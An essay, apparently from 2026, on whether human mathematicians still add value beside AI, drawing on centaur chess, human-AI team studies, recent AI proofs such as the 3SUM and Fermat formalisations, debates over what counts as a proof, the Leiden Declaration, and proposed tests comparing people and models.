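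Even if the argument works, it shows only that there would be demand for mathematicians, not that a mathematician working with a machine would do better than the machine alone. In this imagined world, universities would employ experts who add nothing to the solutions that machines find. Kontorovich expects hiring committees to question candidates in person, because a well-written paper would no longer show that its author understood it.

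### How long the chess teams lasted

Kontorovich says that something like the axiom came true in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. The match showed that computers could narrow the gap between two players, but it did not test whether either player with a computer was better than the computer alone.

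A better test was a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov wrote that human-computer teams dominated even the strongest computers, including a specialised chess machine called Hydra. The winners, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers, beat grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov put this down to the amateurs' skill in managing the programs. So eight years after Deep Blue's victory, people could still improve on a machine's play, and they did not need to be great chess players to do so.

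The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from a few tournaments in which players did not all have the same programs and hardware. The amateurs' three computers may have helped them as much as their judgment did. Kevin Kelly reports in *The Inevitable* that teams won 53 games and unaided programs won 42 at a similar event in 2014, but these totals mean little without the number of games each side played.

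There is no agreed date when human help stopped improving a chess program's play. Kontorovich recalls only that overruling the program soon tended to lose games, and that people then lost interest in tournaments for human-machine teams. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, almost every game now ends in a draw. This suggests that people add little, but also that they have little room to improve on the programs, since good play on both sides seems to lead to a draw.

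Mathematics and chess both involve a long search for a sequence of allowed steps, and a computer can check every step. But a chess player has to commit to one move, so a team that follows bad human advice may lose. A team working on a proof can try both the person's idea and the machine's and keep whichever proof Lean accepts, so bad advice wastes time and computing power but cannot make a correct proof wrong.

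Mathematics also lacks the fixed goal that chess has, and mathematicians have changed their minds about what counts as success. *Math after AI*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, recalls that Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century won jobs in equation-solving duels and kept their formulas secret. Euclid, by contrast, owes much of his fame to organising results that others had found. Because the goal can change, people have more ways to contribute than a chess player has. They can change the question or decide that a different kind of answer would be more useful. These contributions may not help, however. If machines also became better than people at choosing questions, human intervention could do as much harm as it eventually did in chess.

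### Experiments on other kinds of work

No published experiment seems to have given the same research problems to mathematicians working with a model and to the model alone. Researchers have run many such experiments on other kinds of work, and in 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 of them. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. They also did relatively well at creating things and badly at making decisions.

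A likely reason for the losses is that people cannot always tell when the AI is right, so they sometimes overrule it wrongly. Lean largely removes this danger for proofs, so the average result may understate how well a person and an AI do together on them. The result is more worrying for choosing research problems, because no program can check that choice.

### What people contributed in 2026

Without controlled experiments, the best evidence comes from cases where researchers recorded what the person and the machine each did. In August an Anthropic employee asked the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. According to *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude at first expressed doubt about its finding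 and reached the result "after some encouraging prompts". The encouragement may have been necessary, but giving it requires no mathematical skill, and a program could do it.

In the next case, people did their mathematical work after the discovery. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had made it only slightly faster. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points of a network. The standard methods take about n³ steps for a network of n points. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too.

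Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with algorithms whose exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent cuts the number of steps by less than 2%, and the algorithm's overhead is enormous. But many arguments about what computers cannot do quickly had relied on those assumptions.

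An Anthropic model found the central algorithm while working on something else. An employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard. The model found a faster way to solve that problem. The session used 16 million output tokens and no human input. Both 3SUM and shortest paths can be reduced to calculating selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Don Coppersmith published a method in 1982 that calculates the whole product through a branching series of steps. The new algorithm skips the branches that lead only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other multiplication methods and failed.

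Anthropic gave them the algorithm in September. They simplified and strengthened it, connected it to reductions that specialists already knew, and derived a version that refutes three more conjectures. They left out some slightly faster algorithms they had generated with Claude, because these were much more complicated. Claude also helped them write and check details. The model had found the original algorithm without them, but their work made the result more useful and easier to understand. Nobody reported asking the model to do that later work alone.

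Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) then improved the result in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, replacing the tables with an elementary method of adding and subtracting totals over sets. Their solution for 3SUM takes about five pages, compared with about 18 for the original explanation of the central algorithm, and lowers the exponent to 1.965. Without setting out to, they also found faster algorithms for deciding whether five, seven or any larger odd number of entries add up to a target, a question that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open.

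This looks like a good example of people and a machine doing better together, since the search for a simpler explanation led to a new theorem. Chan and colleagues write that they would not have seriously attempted their approach without the machine's more complicated solution. But they found that an AI-generated solution on a public website appeared to use the same elementary method. By 21 October, the best Lean-checked result on that site had an exponent of about 1.921, lower than theirs, though nobody had written an explanation of it. So the human contribution is clearer in the explanation and the new theorem than in the speed of the algorithm.

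The result also raised new questions. Fischer (2026) notes in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that many old arguments for the difficulty of other problems no longer count as evidence, so researchers have to find out which of those problems are still hard. A finished chess game doesn't raise questions like these. Machines may answer them too, but a person who notices a good question can help even if a machine answers it.

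Sometimes the machine provides the first idea and people do most of the rest. For *Preprocessed 3SUM* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol suggested a general approach to one part of the problem, but did not work out how fast it would be. The researchers developed the remaining tools and the full algorithm without AI. The model was useful, but this case doesn't show that it needed the researchers' help, because they did not ask it to finish the job.

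### Two runs at Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem twice, with different amounts of human help, which allows a rougher but more direct comparison. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the task was to turn known mathematics into Lean. In August 2026 dozens of agents did this in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people sometimes told the agents what to do first or cheered them on, but "wrote no mathematics". The only Lean code people wrote was a single line stating the theorem. One of the researcher Tianyi Peng's instructions was to finish a particular theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

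Peng's larger contribution was Prove2Me, a platform designed earlier with collaborators at Columbia University. It keeps a map of which statements depend on which others, so agents can see what still needs a proof. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. Anthropic explains that the project succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me. People had organised the work in a way the agents had not managed themselves, though they had not supplied a missing mathematical idea.

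Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that by November a team of agents could work without Peng's instructions or Prove2Me.

| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Messages during the run | Occasional instructions from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
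| Coordination | Prove2Me | A general-purpose database |

The automatic reminders also encouraged the lead agent to keep going, so a program had taken over both encouragement and coordination. The human direction that had seemed important in August was unnecessary three months later.

The comparison is confounded, though, because the second team used a newer model and many more agents. It also started with 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved and a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem. The milestones provided much of the direction a supervisor would give, so some of that direction had only moved to the start of the run. People also had to build the new system. More than half of their earlier runs with 100 agents had to be stopped or restarted because a single shared computer ran out of capacity.

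Neither run shows how much people help when the proof is unknown. The work on the Riemann hypothesis, which started with Levent Alpöge's idea of combining two techniques, is more likely to be a case where a person and a machine did better than the machine alone. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August when challenged to do so without guidance, and succeeded in November with Alpöge's guidance. But the model had probably improved in between, so his guidance may not explain the whole difference. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, which shows that many open problems don't need such guidance.

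### Why ten times faster can mean 50% more

Mathematicians' accounts of working with AI are easier to find than experiments. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it can often do in minutes what would have taken them hours. They attribute this to AI being good at some steps and still bad at others. Similarly, a plane that flew ten times as fast would not get travellers from London to Rome in a tenth of the time, because they would still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

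If proving takes a fraction p of a mathematician's time and becomes s times as fast, the time per result falls to

1 − p + p/s

of what it was. Suppose proving takes 40% of the time and becomes ten times as fast. The total is then 60% + 4% = 64%, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.64, or about 1.56. Even if proofs took no time at all, output would rise by a factor of only 1.67. The 40% is an assumption, but it shows that a huge improvement in proving is consistent with dynomight's modest estimate.

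The gain grows quickly once AI speeds up the other steps. Suppose the remaining 60% is split equally among finding questions, writing up the result and understanding it.

| Steps that become ten times as fast | Time per result | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Proving | 64% | 1.56 times |
| Proving and writing up | 46% | 2.2 times |
| Proving, writing up and finding questions | 28% | 3.6 times |
| All four | 10% | 10 times |

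These figures compare a person who has AI with the same person without it, so they don't measure whether the person improves on the machine. Dynomight's 50% is also a personal impression, and such impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

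People may also be unable to achieve the last row of the table. Better explanations can help, but a person probably can't learn to understand new mathematics ten times as fast. Dynomight regards understanding as part of doing mathematics, and points out that this limits the pace however good AI becomes. If the other three steps took no time and understanding took as long as before, output could never exceed five times its old level. A machine working alone would not have this limit, so if only the number of theorems counted, the person would be slowing it down.

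The person could raise the limit by studying only some of the results. Someone who studied one result in ten could keep up with 50 times the old output, but would contribute nothing to the other nine. Studying the tenth would still be worthwhile if it sometimes led to a question or a simplification that the machines would not have produced.

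## Is the human advantage true by definition?

Better machines could in principle remove every human advantage discussed so far, including the ability to help a machine. Some mathematicians and philosophers argue that people would still have a place in mathematics, whatever machines achieve. They define "proof" or "mathematics" in terms of people, or they argue that only people can decide which mathematics matters to them.

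### What counts as a proof

About a hundred years ago David Hilbert gave a definition of proof that does not mention people. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, states it roughly as follows. A proof is a list of formal statements

A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ

in which every Aᵢ either is an axiom of logic or follows from earlier entries, because some statement Aⱼ and the statement "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ" both appear before it. The last entry is the theorem. Lean's rules are different, but the idea is the same.

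By this standard, the 17 million lines of Lean that Levent Alpöge released in November are a proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if nobody ever reads them. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede disagree in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that people must be able to share and understand a proof, and that it must give them insight. They write that for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then work through the proof themselves instead of taking the author's word for it.

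Neither definition quite matches how mathematicians use the word. Nesterov calls their supposed loyalty to Hilbert's definition a "convenient lie", and knows of no mathematician who submitted an article that strictly followed it. But many mathematicians called Alpöge's result a proof within days, when nobody could yet explain it. De Toffoli and Duede's definition makes more sense as a proposal. They suggest that the flood of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to "articulate a new ideal".

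Two people could agree on every fact about the Lean code and still disagree about whether it is a proof. Weatherall and Wolfson avoid this dispute by separating two qualities. A proof is formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and it has epistemic value if it is well suited to the purposes that proofs serve in mathematics. In these terms, the Riemann proof was formally correct in November but had much less epistemic value than a proof that people understand.

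De Toffoli and Duede's definition also doesn't require a human to find the proof. Mathematicians read, simplified and explained the argument OpenAI's model used to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so that argument should count as a proof even under this definition. The Riemann proof could count as one once somebody explains it. The definition requires that people can understand a proof, but it doesn't give them any advantage in finding one.

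### Mathematics as something people do

Tarik Aougab's guide for students, *Navigating the AI crisis*, goes further and defines mathematics itself as a human practice. Aougab argues that mathematics developed alongside dancing, music and cooking because people enjoyed these things and they brought people closer. On this definition, machines cannot do all the mathematics as long as there are people, just as they cannot do all the dancing.

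Aougab expects students to ask what happens if AI also becomes better at explaining mathematics. Aougab answers in the guide that AI cannot, by definition, be better than humans at "the activity of human beings talking to one another". This is true, but by the same reasoning people cannot be better than machines at the activity of machines exchanging messages. A student who wants to understand a proof might still learn more from a machine than from a person.

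The guide's argument about resources is better. If finding truths were the only purpose of mathematics, society should divide its mathematics budget between people and machines according to how much truth each can produce. People would get almost nothing once machines were far ahead. Anyone who objects to this must value something in mathematics besides finding truths, and Aougab thinks people do mathematics mainly because they love it.

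However, the definition cannot ensure that people keep doing mathematics. Aougab accepts that mathematics could die if they stopped, and fears a future in which almost nobody can become a professional expert. According to the guide, even the end of the profession might not be so bad if something like a universal basic income gave people time to create their own mathematics. Aougab wants to protect people's opportunity to think about mathematics, which could be worth protecting even if machines were better at all of it.

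### Deciding what matters

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the computer scientist Braverman (2026) bases the human role on authority instead of a definition. When proofs were hard to find, mathematicians could judge a piece of work by whether it helped reach a well-known goal. Braverman argues that now that machines can produce proofs in bulk, mathematicians have to decide more openly what counts as good research, and keep revising their answer. AI can help them explore the options, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*".

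Critics call this moving the goalposts, and Braverman replies that moving them is part of the job. If someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for lowering their valuations.

The comparison is a good defence of changing what one values. It also implies that theorems proved by people become less valuable, since alchemy would lower the price of mined gold too. Braverman seems to accept this, and separates the value of a proof from the effort that went into it. But if alchemy worked, anyone who had predicted that nobody would ever make gold would still have been wrong. Similarly, mathematicians may decide that hard proofs matter less than they used to, but a prediction that machines would never find them would still be wrong if machines did.

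Having the right to choose is also different from choosing well. Patients decide which risks to accept, although doctors usually know more about those risks. People could similarly keep the final say over which mathematics to support, even if machines had better taste in the sense researchers can measure. Braverman adds that a community is a credible judge only if plenty of its members still do mathematics, so this authority depends on people keeping up their skills.

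### The god of the gaps

Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao warn in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that defenders of human intelligence may end up with a "god of the gaps" philosophy. The term describes the argument, made by some religious thinkers, that whatever science cannot explain is evidence of God. Each new discovery leaves that argument with less evidence. Klowden and Tao imagine a future AI at least as good as human experts in all practical respects. People could respond by giving human thought a special status that no machine could earn, however well it performed. But people are also unreliable and sometimes succeed through rote memory or luck, and Klowden and Tao note that we tend to judge machines more harshly for the same failings.

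Their warning applies most strongly to claims about ability. People have said that machines can find counterexamples but not prove general theorems, or that they can prove theorems but not build theories. Machines could close each gap, and have already closed the first. Defenders of a human advantage would then have to find another gap, as happened with chess, which many people considered a good test of intelligence until computers won.

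The objection does not refute Aougab's definition or Braverman's claim to authority, because machines will not become people however much they improve. But a claim that is true whatever machines do cannot support a prediction about what they will do. Defining mathematics as a human practice does not imply that people will solve more of First Proof's next ten questions than a model will, or that students will learn more from people than from a model. The definition may still help to clarify what mathematics is for, and therefore what universities should teach and fund.

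"Machines can't do mathematics" sounds like a claim about ability, but people can also use it as a definition. If a machine proves an important theorem, the speaker can reply that this was not mathematics because no human did it. That reply makes the sentence true by definition, so the speaker can no longer use it to argue that people are better at proving theorems.

Klowden and Tao prefer to compare human intelligence to the Earth. Astronomers discovered that our planet is not the centre of the universe, but we still have good reason to care about it more than about other planets. Chess is also thriving even though machines are stronger than human players, who use the programs to train and explore new ideas.

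### Was the four colour proof a proof?

A definition that people adopt only after machines have met the old one looks like special pleading. One can check whether anyone held the new standard before then, and whether its defenders also apply it to human work. The four colour theorem is a useful case because its proof started a similar dispute 50 years ago.

The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) describes the main steps, which are roughly these:

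1. Suppose that some map needs more than four colours, and take the smallest one.
2. Show that it must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain finite list.
3. Show that none of the arrangements on the list can occur in a smallest map of this kind.
4. So there is no such map.

The computer carried out the third step. Duede and Davey (2024) report in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that it had to check 1,834 cases, which took more than a month. Nobody could have checked them all by hand.

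In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko questioned whether the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem was a proof in the traditional sense. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a person could look it over and verify it. To him, belief in the theorem seemed to need an extra premise, that carefully written programs reliably give true results. People can learn this only from experience, much as they learn that a thermometer works. Tymoczko accepted that mathematicians knew the theorem, but concluded that their knowledge was partly empirical.

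Another philosopher, Tyler Burge, replied in 1998 by comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma that morning can use it without testing their memory, and "my memory is reliable" does not become a premise of the proof. Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way unless they had reason to suspect a fault, because it carried out their own reasoning and they understood exactly what it did.

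The demand that people be able to survey a proof was not invented to exclude computers. In 1628 René Descartes already wanted to go through an argument in one uninterrupted movement of thought. But mathematicians do not apply this standard consistently to one another. They accepted the classification of finite simple groups, although no one person could check its 15,000 pages. They also accepted Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four colour theorem for 11 years, although it was short enough to survey. Accepting the classification but rejecting Appel and Haken's proof only because no one person could check it all would be a double standard.

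*Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (De Toffoli 2021) replaces surveyability with shareability, a more workable standard. An argument is shareable if people with the right training could grasp it and see why it is supposed to be correct. They may divide the work among themselves, so the classification qualifies. De Toffoli also discusses Shinichi Mochizuki's argument for the abc conjecture, a statement about adding whole numbers. Many mathematicians think the argument has serious gaps, while others say that nobody has the training to follow it. De Toffoli then considers aliens who could see in one easy step that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms, and concludes that they would probably reach many results they could not share with us. The standard is not special pleading, because De Toffoli applied it to people, machines and imaginary aliens years before the Riemann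 proof.

Insight is harder to defend as a condition for being a proof. De Toffoli's 2021 definition requires a correct deductive argument that starts from accepted premises and that people can share, but does not mention insight. Mathematicians also regularly accept long human proofs that work through one case after another and explain little. Insight is a good reason to prefer one proof to another, as William Thurston said in the 1990s, but a lack of insight has not usually stopped mathematicians from calling an argument a proof.

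Duede used the word "proof" more broadly in 2024. Duede and Davey considered an AI that finds an argument by a process nobody understands, where the argument is too complex for any person to check, and they called this argument a proof. They also held that people could know the result on purely rational grounds if a proof checker accepted it and people understood how the checker worked. This is close to what happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Duede could consistently believe that people now know the hypothesis is true but still lack the kind of proof they want.

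Haken used the words in almost the opposite way. In a 1978 speech that Gamburd describes, he used "proof" for the complete sequence of logical steps and "demonstration" for the account that people read. He said the computer could have printed the proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

Mathematicians gradually accepted computer-assisted proofs as they found new ways to build confidence in them, such as publishing code that others could run and stating clearly which parts of an argument depended on calculation. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, was a harder case. Twelve referees spent years on it and were still only 99% sure that it was correct. De Toffoli writes that the mathematical community accepted it without reservations only in 2017, after a full formal proof that was checked by computer.

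Gamburd would reply that people devised the strategies of both proofs and could explain them to one another. Gamburd draws the important line "where the understanding leaves", and thinks machines could be very useful without crossing it. In November 2026 nobody could explain the whole Riemann proof, so it does differ from the four colour theorem. But this difference depends on how far people have got with one proof, and it will shrink as they study it.

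### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) bases its advice to mathematicians on the view that mathematics is a human practice. It asks them to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for the correctness of their results, and "affirm the humanity of authorship" by giving credit only to people. A working group of mathematicians and other scholars wrote the declaration after a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025 and published it on 2 June 2026. Its *Signatories* page lists 4,443 people.

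In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), a member of the group, wrote that the primary goal of mathematics is "to expand human understanding". Ulrike Tillmann, vice president of the International Mathematical Union, which endorsed the declaration, wrote that mathematics "is, and should always remain, a profoundly human endeavour". If mathematics were human by definition, nobody would need to say that it should remain so, which is why the declaration makes more sense as a statement of what mathematicians want to protect.

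Timothy Gowers attended the conference but did not sign the Leiden Declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (July 2026), he wrote that he was glad the declaration existed but uncertain about several of its confident statements. He was unsure what it would mean to affirm the humanity of authorship for the unit distance problem. People had developed the mathematics that OpenAI's model used, and others explained its argument afterwards, but he thought no person should be credited with the solution.

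Gowers imagined a future in which AI solves many problems, proves its results formally and explains them well to anyone who asks. He wondered what reason there would be to resist it. He would be sad that mathematicians would lose much of the fun of their work, but he found it hard to argue that the world should do mathematics the slow way because a tiny fraction of people enjoy it. He suggested that theorems might no longer carry mathematicians' names and that people might get used to this, since astronomers don't name stars after themselves.

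He worried most that mathematical culture might disappear. He imagined a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers would survive, but nobody would know how to use them, and reviving the subject would take decades. AI could have a similar effect if people no longer had a reason to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, the literature might be far larger than today's, with no community that understood it.

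To prevent this, Gowers would change what mathematicians reward. If one person gets an AI to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another works out how to explain the solution to other mathematicians, the second should get most of the credit. Research mathematicians might become curators who choose what is worth knowing from a vast amount of machine-made mathematics and write books about it.

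Gowers expected people to be better than AI at curating only "for a little while yet". A future version of ChatGPT might ask about a reader's background and tastes, then write the ideal textbook for them. If everyone had their own textbook, mathematics might stop being a shared activity, though he thought an AI could in principle fix that too by teaching many people the same things.

### Experts who are no longer the best

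Gowers's fear is a reason to keep human experts, but not evidence that they are better than machines. He expects AI to eventually overtake people in all aspects of mathematical problem solving, and perhaps also in posing problems and building theories. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Asaf Hadari and Thomas Koberda argue similarly for preserving human mathematical traditions, even if mathematics can progress without people. They think each generation has a responsibility to look after its knowledge for the next.

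If the experts disappeared, the loss would depend partly on how good machines had become. In Gowers's pandemic example, there is no AI to teach new mathematicians. If machines could explain the whole literature clearly, people might be able to rebuild a community of experts much faster, provided enough of them wanted to. The loss could then be smaller, even for someone who values the community for its own sake.

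Braverman also gives a practical reason to keep human mathematicians. If machines do most of the world's intellectual work, people will need mathematical training to govern the machines without blindly accepting their output. Braverman estimates that the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, so supporting them is not a large expense for the country.

These experts would have to notice when something was wrong, but they would not have to outperform the machines, just as an auditor does not have to run a company better than its managers. No definition of mathematics can guarantee that the experts would notice. If machines produced mathematics that no one could follow, mathematicians might still have students, seminars and a thriving culture, but they would be of little use as a safeguard.

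## Which tests could settle the question?

Better machines could refute the claim that people are better at some task, though not a definition. Most results that make the news are weaker evidence about such claims than they seem. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose people would have a 95% chance of winning this year's contest at some task if their advantage were stable, and an 80% chance if they had only a temporary lead. If people win, the odds that the advantage is stable rise by a factor of

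0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19.

Someone who started at even odds would now consider a stable advantage 54% likely. The change is small because a human win was likely under both explanations. A machine win had a 5% chance if the advantage was stable and a 20% chance under the other explanation, so it would move the same person's odds to four to one against a stable advantage, or a 20% chance.

Beating the same model again does little to raise the odds that the human advantage will last. Four wins would double those odds if they were independent, but the same weaknesses in the model would help people each time. Wins against a series of better models count for more, since a temporary lead should shrink as models improve.

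| Model generation | Chance of a human win if the advantage is stable | Chance if it is temporary | Odds of a stable advantage if people have won every contest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 |
| Second | 95% | 60% | 1.9 to 1 |
| Third | 95% | 40% | 4.5 to 1 |
| Fourth | 95% | 20% | 21 to 1 |

If the machine won the fourth contest instead, the odds would be about 3.6 to 1 against a stable advantage, despite three human wins.

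The table assumes that a temporary lead would mostly disappear within four generations. If that took thirty generations, people would probably win all four contests whether their lead was temporary or lasting. Tests can therefore rule out a lead that closes by a stated date, but nothing can rule out Paul Cohen's prediction that computers will replace mathematicians one day.

Models from different companies may also be too similar to count as separate trials. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes three groups that proved Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously and in very similar ways, at least two of them with AI. Anthropic also reproduced many of the results OpenAI had recently announced.

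Another reason announcements of machine successes are weak evidence is that models of very different ability can produce them. Suppose a company tries a model on 1,000 open problems. It will almost certainly have a success to announce whether the model solves one in ten or one in a hundred. The number of problems solved, about 100 or about ten, would easily distinguish the two models.

Six kinds of test would give better evidence, provided researchers repeated them with each new generation of models.

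### Sealed problems at the same cost

First Proof already uses questions with unpublished answers, but the only people in its comparison knew the answers beforehand. A fairer version would recruit other mathematicians from each contributor's field and give them the same question, deadline and budget as the machine.

Giving mathematicians the same budget as a machine can sharply limit their time. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers in October cost $36. If a mathematician's time costs $60 an hour, that pays for less than four minutes a problem, while the $1,888 spent on ProofCouncil's answers pays for about three hours. Organisers should therefore test both sides at several budgets, from a few minutes to several weeks of a mathematician's time. People would have an advantage if they overtook the machines at the larger budgets. That advantage would look stable if they kept overtaking them at the same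 budget as models improved. If people needed more time to overtake each new model, or never overtook it, the advantage would be temporary or already gone.

The main confounder is the choice of questions. First Proof's contributors tried their questions on public models first, which made the final set harder for machines. Drawing questions at random from everything submitted would avoid this. The choice of models also matters. Castelvecchi reports that the June round admitted only publicly available ones, which excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so beating every entrant did not show that humans could beat the best machines.

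Litt held a small contest of this kind in December 2025. He gave GPT 5.2 Pro a draft paper that only sketched the proofs of two lemmas, and raced the model to write them out in full. Litt won, but both of the model's proofs were essentially correct, and he liked one of its steps enough to use it. Since the sketches already contained the ideas, the race mostly tested how fast each side could fill in details.

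A fixed list of problems makes it easier to compare generations of models. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a list of open problems, graded by importance with the help of an editorial board of mathematicians, as a "denominator" for AI's contributions. However, each problem can be used only once, because later models may have read the published solution. There is also no human score for comparison, because nobody had solved the problems when they were listed.

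### Counting hints

Researchers could measure Timothy Gowers's hint length for people and models on the same proofs. They would choose finished but unpublished proofs and write a series of hints for each, from a general suggestion such as "look for a counterexample" to the name of the key construction. Experts and models would get one hint at a time until they could complete the proof. Researchers could restart a model as often as they liked, but they would need several experts for each proof because a person cannot forget a hint.

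If people needed fewer bits of guidance than machines, they would have an advantage at finding ideas. But machines can make up for missing hints by searching. A model that needs four more bits than a person can instead try 2⁴ = 16 times as many possibilities, and making computing ten times cheaper would alone close a gap of about 3.3 bits. People would have a lasting advantage only if models still needed more hints when they could use all the computing power their owners were willing to buy.

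The result would depend heavily on who wrote the hints. People would probably write hints that other people find helpful, but a hint that names an obscure technique would be more useful to a model that has read about the technique than to an expert who has not.

Nobody seems to have run this test, but the June round of First Proof hints at what the result might be. Johannes Schmitt, whose team built the winning system, told Castelvecchi why machines had failed on three problems. In some cases they lacked "one more critical and unexpected idea" that the human solution used. In others they had the right overall approach but could not work out all the details. More hints would help with the missing ideas, but more time or care might be enough to work out the details.

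### Models that know nothing after a certain date

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. The same design could test theory-building in mathematics. Researchers would train a model on text written before a theory existed, give it the problems of the time and have experts judge whether it came up with anything equivalent. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) states the essential rule that every stage of training must use only material from before the target research.

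A clear success would refute the claim that only people can build theories. It would also be evidence against Zahavy's argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models are structurally unable to leap from experience to new axioms. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that a current model could plausibly deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, and doubts only that it could have formulated them. His example comes from physics, where the leap starts from observations of the world. It is less clear that a mathematician needs such observations to invent a definition.

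A model's failure to invent a theory would be harder to interpret than success, because the model might just be weak. Researchers could check this by leaving some older theorems out of the training data and asking the model to prove them. If it could not, its failure to invent a theory would be little evidence of a lasting human advantage.

Several groups tried the method in 2026. The Chinese newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that Michael Hla trained on material from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the lift thought experiment that later helped Einstein. One of the model's answers was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and often just imitated the language of old physics texts.

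The largest such model that its makers knew of was talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* mentions Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers as an example of a later discovery that a model like this might reach. Turing's paper would be a good target for mathematics because its main achievement was a definition, and Alonzo Church published an equivalent one the same year, so the idea was within people's reach. But talkie would start at a disadvantage because Kurt Gödel published the incompleteness theorem in 1931, just after the cutoff, and much of the earlier work in logic was in German.

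Levine and colleagues began with a much easier task, writing short programs in Python, a language that did not exist in 1930. Models trained on old text saw a few examples and had 100 attempts at each program. They solved far fewer tasks than models trained on the web, and all their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. One model wrote a decoder for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the encoder. Results improved slowly as the models grew.

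Scanning software makes so many mistakes with old texts that a model trained on its raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Later facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany also leaked into Talkie. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge Talkie's answers during training, which breaks Hawkins's rule.

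*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two ways to detect leaks, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The first is to measure how badly the model predicts a description of each event, since the error should rise for events after the cutoff. The second is to ask the model about each event directly, where a correct answer about anything after 1913 indicates a leak. These checks work for famous events but might miss a single modern footnote to an old mathematics paper, which could be enough to reveal a theory to the model.

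So far, then, the failures are weak evidence. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect enough old text to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT of 2022, which was much weaker than the models that solved open problems in 2026. If the supply of old text limits how capable these models can become, the test may never fairly assess machines on theories as old as Turing's.

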